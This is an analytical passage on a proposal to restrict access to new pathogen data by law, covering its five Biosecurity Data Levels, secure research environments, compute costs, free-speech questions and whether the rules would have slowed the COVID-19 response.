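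That window can close quickly. In less than twenty years, cryptography went from a field of a few dozen academics to a standard part of every web browser. The most worrying biological tools may still be at the earlier stage, since the developers of the 13 that RAND rated "Red" are probably few enough to meet in one room. But most of those tools are already fully open, so an agreement now would mainly safeguard future tools. Chan and colleagues cite a count showing that developers released almost as many AI-enabled biological tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

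Of these fields, encryption is the closest match to AI models and datasets in how easily it can be copied. The controls on it failed, which shows that similar rules for models and datasets are likely to let some copies through. Most people are probably better off because the controls failed, since strong encryption protects their bank accounts and messages. But that is no reason to think it would be harmless for a model that could help design a pandemic virus to spread just as freely.

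Disagreements about harm were hard to resolve because officials often could not show their evidence without spreading dangerous information. The cryptographers' group had to accept the need for secrecy as a working assumption. *The Progressive*'s editors could not read the full case against them. Scientists who want to challenge RAND's ratings of undisclosed tools face a similar problem.

The select agent rules avoided much of this. The list was public, and most of the diseases on it had already killed people. Before the first version took effect, the American Society for Microbiology asked more than 11,000 of its members for comments, and the government adopted many of the suggestions it received. The Dutch demand for an export licence, by contrast, took scientists by surprise. The president of the Dutch academy of sciences attacked it fiercely and later regretted his tone.

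## Should access to new pathogen data be restricted by law?

American and Dutch officials tried to restrict the H5N1 results after the experiments were finished and two journals had the papers. Under the most developed proposal for binding rules on scientific training data, scientists would decide before an experiment begins who may see the data. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues argued for this proposal in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, February 2026). Most of the detail is in a paper on securing pathogen data that Bloomfield and colleagues first presented in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

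News coverage overstated support for the proposal. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework, and Iraola Iribarren (2026), in *Experts warn open access bio-data could help AI design dangerous pathogens*, described an open letter from them. Those researchers had endorsed an earlier, more general appeal for some system of data access control. It was written after a conference for the 50th anniversary of Asilomar, and four of the *Science* article's twelve authors had joined it.

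### Five levels of data

The proposal sorts pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from them. The name is similar to that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are unrelated, so data from a high-containment laboratory could need no controls.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who could use them |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below | Anyone |
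| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | People with an account, whose use the provider logs and limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals change hosts, survive outside them or escape detection | People who have proved who they are and log in with a physical security key |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, or escape immunity and treatment | People with approval for a particular use, inside a trusted research environment |
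| BDL-4 | What makes a potential pandemic virus worse than its known natural forms | People screened in advance, inside a trusted research environment with extra checks |

Jassi Pannu, senior author on the *Science* article, explained in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards* why the rules would not cover existing data. The smallpox genome is already online, and she thinks removing such material from the internet would take a huge effort with little chance of success. Most existing data is also raw sequence data. GenBank, a public repository, holds more than 40 petabytes of it, and nobody knows what many of the sequences do. Judd (2026), in a memo for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, notes that GenBank also contains many sequences from select agents, since the select agent rules cover only physical possession.

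Pannu is more concerned about datasets that scientists have yet to produce. The US government's Genesis Mission, the OpenAI Foundation and the Biohub research organisation are paying for large new scientific datasets, which could include systematic measurements of the effects of changing a gene. She chose to focus controls on data partly because academics share their models openly and probably won't stop. Far fewer people can produce measurements of function than can retrain a model, because the measurements require a laboratory, money and expertise. Keeping the most sensitive data secure would also make open models less worrying, because people would have less data to retrain them with.

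Pannu guessed that 99% of data would stay unrestricted, though nobody has counted. She estimated that BDL-3 and BDL-4 would affect perhaps a few dozen laboratories at most. BDL-1 would affect many more because it covers new sequences from any virus that infects a eukaryote, which hospital laboratories, vets and plant scientists all produce. Someone would need an account to download next year's genome of a common flu strain but could download thousands of nearly identical older ones without one, so the requirement would add little protection in that case.

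Some of the security methods in the proposal are still immature. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that watermarks, which would help officials trace a leaked dataset, are hard to preserve when people edit the data. Recognising users by how they type takes months of observation. Planted decoy records would reveal an intruder, but they could mislead legitimate scientists if they ended up in a vaccine study.

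### From planned experiment to appeal

Under the proposal, Congress would create a Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would write and regularly revise classification rules that specify the virus families, properties and quantities of data at each level.

For example, before a laboratory measures how mutations in a virus affect its escape from antibodies, the lead scientist enters the virus and the planned measurements into a simple tool that the Board provides. Because the virus infects humans and the experiment concerns immune escape, the data belong at BDL-3 or higher. If the virus comes from a family that could cause a pandemic, they probably belong at BDL-4. An institutional or regional committee then checks her classification by a fixed deadline. If the experiment is on the Board's list of more worrying types, the Board or a group of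 its members also reviews it.

If the committee chooses BDL-4 and she thinks BDL-3 is right, she can appeal to an independent body, much as companies can challenge some Environmental Protection Agency decisions before a separate tribunal. The proposal includes the deadline and the appeal because scientists have found NIH's data access committees slow, hard to challenge and sometimes arbitrary.

The proposal doesn't say how many days the committee would have, or what happens if it misses the deadline. Automatic approval would let dangerous projects through when the committee is overworked, while automatic refusal would make the guarantee of little use to the scientist. A sensible rule might let her start collecting data on time but keep the results at the higher level until the committee decides.

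Classifying data may also be harder than the authors hope. They criticise earlier dual-use policies for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", because reviewers can argue endlessly about the phrase, but their own levels cover data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model a dangerous property. They know that the Board would have to turn these definitions into objective rules, and a list of virus families and types of measurement would help. But most of the mutations in the table probably won't benefit the virus, and the lead scientist can't tell beforehand which few will make it more dangerous than its natural form.

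The reviewers would also be only partly independent. Bloomfield and colleagues want a neutral arbiter because they think biosafety committees and similar bodies leave too much to people who benefit from the research. But under their plan, a committee at the scientist's own institution could still make the first check. The Board would review the most worrying experiments directly, which limits the harm if that committee is too lenient, as long as the scientist describes her experiment accurately.

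### Inside a trusted research environment

Once the table exists, the virologist from the young vaccine company in Nairobi applies to use it. She describes her project, and she and her company sign an agreement that limits the work to a public-interest purpose. She may also have to take biosecurity training. After approval, she logs in with at least two proofs of identity.

A researcher sends her code to an isolated computing environment instead of downloading the data table. The environment accepts no incoming internet connections and runs only permitted software. It gives her the columns her project needs and, where possible, a processed version of a sequence instead of the sequence itself. It also records each job she runs. If she trains a model, she uses chips inside the environment, which also needs protections to stop the model from revealing its training data.

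A human reviewer then checks whatever the researcher wants to take out. Averages, statistics and vetted summaries are allowed, but dangerous sequences, advice on how to improve them, and the weights of models trained on highly hazardous data are not. Models trained on less sensitive data might be allowed out after a safety evaluation, with conditions on their use.

Health researchers already use secure environments to study sensitive data. OpenSAFELY, which England set up during the COVID-19 pandemic, lets scientists run code on patients' records without seeing the records. The US National COVID Cohort Collaborative has a similar system. Bloomfield and colleagues cite both as evidence that secure environments can support useful research on a large scale, though not yet large AI training runs.

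But these environments suit health records better than pathogen data. A researcher studying a drug wants to know its effect across thousands of people, so the environment can release an average and keep each patient's record private. A virologist can't choose a vaccine target from averages. She needs to know which mutations escape antibodies, and an attacker would want the same information.

A workable compromise would be to give her a ranking of the variants already circulating in East Africa, which would answer her question without releasing most of the table. The person who approves it would have to know enough virology to recognise when a ranking reveals too much, and respond quickly enough for her to use it. Privacy specialists who check health statistics may not have that knowledge.

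Pannu argues that scientists could benefit from the arrangement because a shared platform would combine datasets that individual laboratories now keep separately. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* also treats secure, tiered data sharing as a way to help research, noting that biological AI needs more well-curated, laboratory-validated data than scientists now have. This benefit depends on who runs the data environments. Pannu would have universities and large collaborations build them to government standards, since researchers have disliked some government-built ones. If ten universities each build their own, a virologist may need ten approvals and still be unable to combine their datasets.

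### Covering everyone, or starting with funders

Bloomfield and colleagues want the rules to bind all scientists because much pathogen research and model-building happens at institutions that receive no government funding. Pannu says officials know the work they fund fairly well but know much less about private laboratories. A law would also stop a laboratory from escaping the rules by changing funders.

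A legal restriction might change companies' publishing habits less than universities', since drug companies already keep valuable data to themselves. The larger risk is that a company trains a model on its private data and then releases the model. Pannu says that anyone who trains a model on restricted data should share it only in a secure way, since open weights would give away much of what the data controls were meant to protect. A law would need to apply that condition to models trained on a company's own data as well as on data from a controlled repository.

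If Congress doesn't act quickly, the authors want NIH and its equivalents abroad to write a first version of the rules, though they call an NIH-only system undesirable. NIH developed protections for volunteers at its own research hospital before legislators took up the subject, and its recombinant DNA guidelines filled a similar gap.

Starting with grant conditions would let NIH find out how many projects fall into each level and how often reviewers disagree before Congress makes anything permanent. But a temporary measure can also remove the pressure for a law, as with the recombinant DNA guidelines, which are still only a funding condition after fifty years.

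### Would a model need the new data?

The rules would achieve little if AI developers could get the same abilities from data that are already public. According to Pannu, some scientists think a model trained on enough genetic sequences could learn to design working viruses, while others regard sequences as mere observations and think a model also needs data from experiments that change a virus and record the effect. The proposal puts its strictest controls on this experimental data.

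The evidence for that choice is thin. The experiments with ESM3 and Evo 2 all involved leaving out or restoring sequences. Restoring them was enough to improve Evo 2's predictions of immune escape, a BDL-3 property, yet the proposal would put new genomes at BDL-1 and leave existing ones unrestricted. It cites no comparable test in which measurements of function gave a model a dangerous ability it couldn't get from sequences. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on governing new models, describes Evo 2 as a sign that models are starting to learn biology directly from sequences.

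Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their levels would need revision if models trained on genomes alone can generally design viruses as well as models also trained on laboratory measurements. Researchers could test this fairly safely with phages by training two copies of a model on the same genomes, adding laboratory measurements for only one, and comparing the viruses they design. If the measurements don't improve the designs, a law restricting access to them would harm vaccine research more than it would improve safety.

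The related objection, that enough measurements are already public, is weaker because good datasets are scarce outside a few areas, as *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* notes. One exception is the virus that causes COVID-19. Scientists have published many measurements of how mutations affect it, so one more table would add little to what an AI developer can already download. The first large table for a family of viruses that nobody has studied closely would add much more. The Board could account for this by asking what is already public before it assigns a level.

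The virologists interviewed for *Virologist Opinions* were often sceptical about both the risks and the benefits of biology-specific AI in the near term, though many expected their views to change as the technology developed. Pannu responded to such scepticism in an interview with Axios by saying that people have repeatedly failed to predict what AI will be able to do. She thinks it is worth trying to prevent the worst outcomes without knowing when they might happen. This uncertainty is a good reason to restrict data that nobody can withdraw after publication, but a weaker reason to restrict all the data that might conceivably matter, because the treatments that open data could produce are also hard to predict.

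### If another country publishes

A foreign laboratory could repeat an experiment and post the results, and one public copy would be enough to defeat the restriction. Other countries would therefore eventually have to join for the proposal to work.

*Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026) argues for an American law first, partly because most data at the higher levels come from the United States. A foreign scientist who wants a table that an American laboratory has kept secure must also repeat the experiment, which takes far more work than copying a file. A law in one country could therefore delay the spread of such data, especially for difficult measurements that few laboratories can make.

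Pannu is optimistic about cooperation. A pandemic virus makes a poor weapon for a state because it would also infect that state's own people, and she thinks China has as much interest as the United States in preventing a pandemic. Her argument seems sound for data on the most dangerous viruses but less convincing for the rest of the system, since governments compete over biotechnology and may suspect that a security rule serves a commercial purpose.

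That suspicion already affects outbreak research. RAND's *Rebuilding Trust in Global Biosecurity* (2026) warns that countries are losing the trust they need to share sequence data quickly, and that strategic rivalry determines who gets what. According to Wellcome, the British research charity, governments are also negotiating rules on sharing genomic data and its benefits through the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Convention on Biological Diversity. A country that sends virus samples abroad will expect its scientists to see the results. If they have to wait for an American committee's approval, the country may stop sending them.

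The *Science* article says that governments should make sure biosecurity concerns "do not exclude researchers from less wealthy institutions or nations", as quoted in Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026). An international platform with reviewers from several countries would be one way to do that. It would also give other governments a reason to adopt the rules, because protecting their own data would get their scientists access to American data.

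### The price of secure computing

Bloomfield and colleagues admit that secure environments are expensive, particularly if scientists train AI models in them. Users might have to pay fees towards running costs even if Congress funded the platform. Large training runs might need a special computing cluster or a partnership with a big cloud company. Pannu said that computing power inside the environment would be ideal, "although we'll see if that would be possible".

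The cost depends heavily on what scientists want to do. Assume that one AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in practice and costs $3 an hour to rent. Further training of a published protein model on the mutation table would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ calculations. The time needed is

(2 × 10¹⁷) ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 500 seconds,

or about eight minutes, for less than a dollar. Training a model the size of Evo 2 from the beginning would take roughly 2.2 × 10²⁴ calculations. That comes to 1.5 million chip-hours and about $4.6 million, and would keep 1,000 chips busy for about two months.

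Most vaccine groups would want to bring a published model into the environment and train it further on the restricted data, which does not require repeating the original training. Computing power is therefore a serious obstacle mainly for the few developers who want to build a large new model with restricted data included from the start.

For everyone else, staff would probably cost more than chips, because people have to approve users, install software, investigate alerts and check outputs. Some of the stronger protections also need special hardware that few academics have. High user fees could deter small laboratories, a risk already apparent with cancer data.

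Restricting access to data can also hurt scientists' careers. Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia, who has served on promotion committees, writes in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) that these committees reward open publications, code and model weights, and that most still wouldn't count a managed-access release as a comparable contribution. He was discussing AI tools, but a young virologist whose best dataset can only be used in a secure environment could have the same problem. Funders could help by giving restricted deposits the same credit as public ones.

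### Free speech

A law that stops scientists from posting their data restricts what they can say about their own work. Bloomfield and colleagues address this only briefly. They cite free expression as a reason for governments to hesitate before restricting data, and they want fast decisions and appeals partly to protect civil liberties. They don't discuss how courts might rule on such a law.

The Pathogen Data Board would work to deadlines, and scientists could appeal its decisions, which would partly meet the appeals panel's objection to the encryption rules. Objective categories would also leave officials less room to suppress findings they merely dislike. Congress could strengthen the system by letting scientists appeal to an ordinary court and requiring the government to justify the restriction.

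The article she writes about her experiment may be harder to regulate than the table. Medical journals publish studies without the patients' records, and a virology journal could likewise publish her methods and general conclusions while the full table stays in the secure environment. But readers will want to know which mutations had the largest effects. A rule that forbids her to name them would restrict the scientific finding as well as the data, and the proposal doesn't say how much of the finding she could publish.

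Privately funded scientists, whom only a law can reach, are also more likely to bring a legal challenge because, unlike grant recipients, they haven't accepted a funder's terms in exchange for money. Applying the rules to everyone, as proposed, would make them more protective than a funding condition but also more vulnerable in court.

### Would the rules have slowed the COVID-19 response?

Turner raised this question in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). He admires the proposal, but thinks it would have put much of the early research on the virus at BDL-3 or even BDL-4. That includes studies of how mutations in the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells, affected its ability to bind to human cells and evade antibodies.

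The authors foresaw this problem, and their longer paper says that policymakers should lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing "a significant and ongoing disease outbreak". Under the proposal in the *Science* article, expert panels would decide on such exceptions. Turner objects that a panel would have had to decide in January 2020, when nobody knew how far the virus would spread and the panel might not yet have met.

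The effect would have differed from one kind of data to another.

| Data | Probable level | Likely effect on the response |
|---|---|---|
| Research on the SARS virus of 2003 | None if it predated the rules, otherwise up to BDL-4 | Small if scientists could still publish the main findings |
| Genome of the new virus, shared on 10 January 2020 | BDL-1 | Small, because users would need only an account |
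| First studies of how the spike protein binds to human cells, from January 2020 | BDL-3 or BDL-4 | Possibly serious until a panel granted an exemption |
| Large tables of spike mutations, from later in 2020 | BDL-3 or BDL-4 | Small if the exemption was already in force |

Vaccine designers needed the SARS-CoV-2 genome before they could start work. According to Pannu, a researcher in China shared it without asking his government's permission. Requiring an account to view the genome might have delayed foreign scientists by a few minutes, but making the researcher wait for a committee to confirm how restricted the data should be could have delayed its release by days. New genomes from an unexplained illness should therefore go online without prior review.

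Scientists could design a COVID-19 vaccine so quickly largely because earlier research on SARS had shown that the spike protein was a good target. The outbreak exemption wouldn't have opened that research before the pandemic, because SARS had stopped spreading years earlier. But vaccine designers mainly needed its conclusion, which researchers could have published from a secure environment. The designers would have lost more if they had needed to search the old measurements for something the original scientists had missed.

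Turner's concern applies most strongly to the first weeks of work on the spike protein. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, 20 days after the genome appeared, and first called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, 61 days after. By then, Moderna and BioNTech were already using structural and functional data to choose vaccine candidates, so an exemption that began only when the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic would have come far too late.

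Pannu points out that computer design took little of the time needed to produce the vaccines, while clinical trials, regulation and distribution took much longer. But if designers can't start without a piece of data, a delay in getting it also delays every later step, and even two weeks could mean many deaths in a pandemic. A delay to data they could work without might not have changed the date of the first vaccine.

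Turner wants an exemption that doesn't depend on bureaucratic deliberation. One way to provide this would be to lower restrictions on data about a virus to BDL-1 automatically once a public health agency confirmed a cluster of human cases. Scientists with an account could then get the data immediately, and the provider would still know who had downloaded them. The panel could restore the restrictions if the outbreak turned out to be small.

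Nobody can recall data released under an exemption once the outbreak ends, so the viruses known to spread among people would end up with the most public data. The word "outbreak" also needs a definition. H5N1 has been spreading among birds for years, and if animal outbreaks count, the exemption could release the kind of results that officials tried to hold back in 2011. Limiting the automatic exemption to outbreaks among people, and leaving animal outbreaks to the panel, would avoid that.

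### The response since February 2026

No government, major funder or data repository appears to have adopted or formally rejected the Biosecurity Data Levels. Pannu told The Cognitive Revolution that the concept was new and that she and her colleagues hoped policymakers would adopt it. The American rules on high-risk research that followed in July deal mainly with experiments, and NIH's draft policy on controlled data still omits pathogens.

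Some institutions are considering data governance more broadly. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues), a Harvard report published in August 2026, includes a separate set of recommendations on governing biological data. Wellcome is asking for critical views on how to manage scientific data now that the conditions for open sharing are changing. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues at RAND have produced a toolkit for institutions deciding whether to disclose hazardous information, which a university could use without waiting for a law.

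The British government may be the closest to acting on data, though it is looking at a different part of the problem. The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reports that ministers are considering whether to intervene in partnerships between AI companies and academic institutions with large genome datasets. The newspaper's sources described this as an open question, while plans for synthesis screening were further along.
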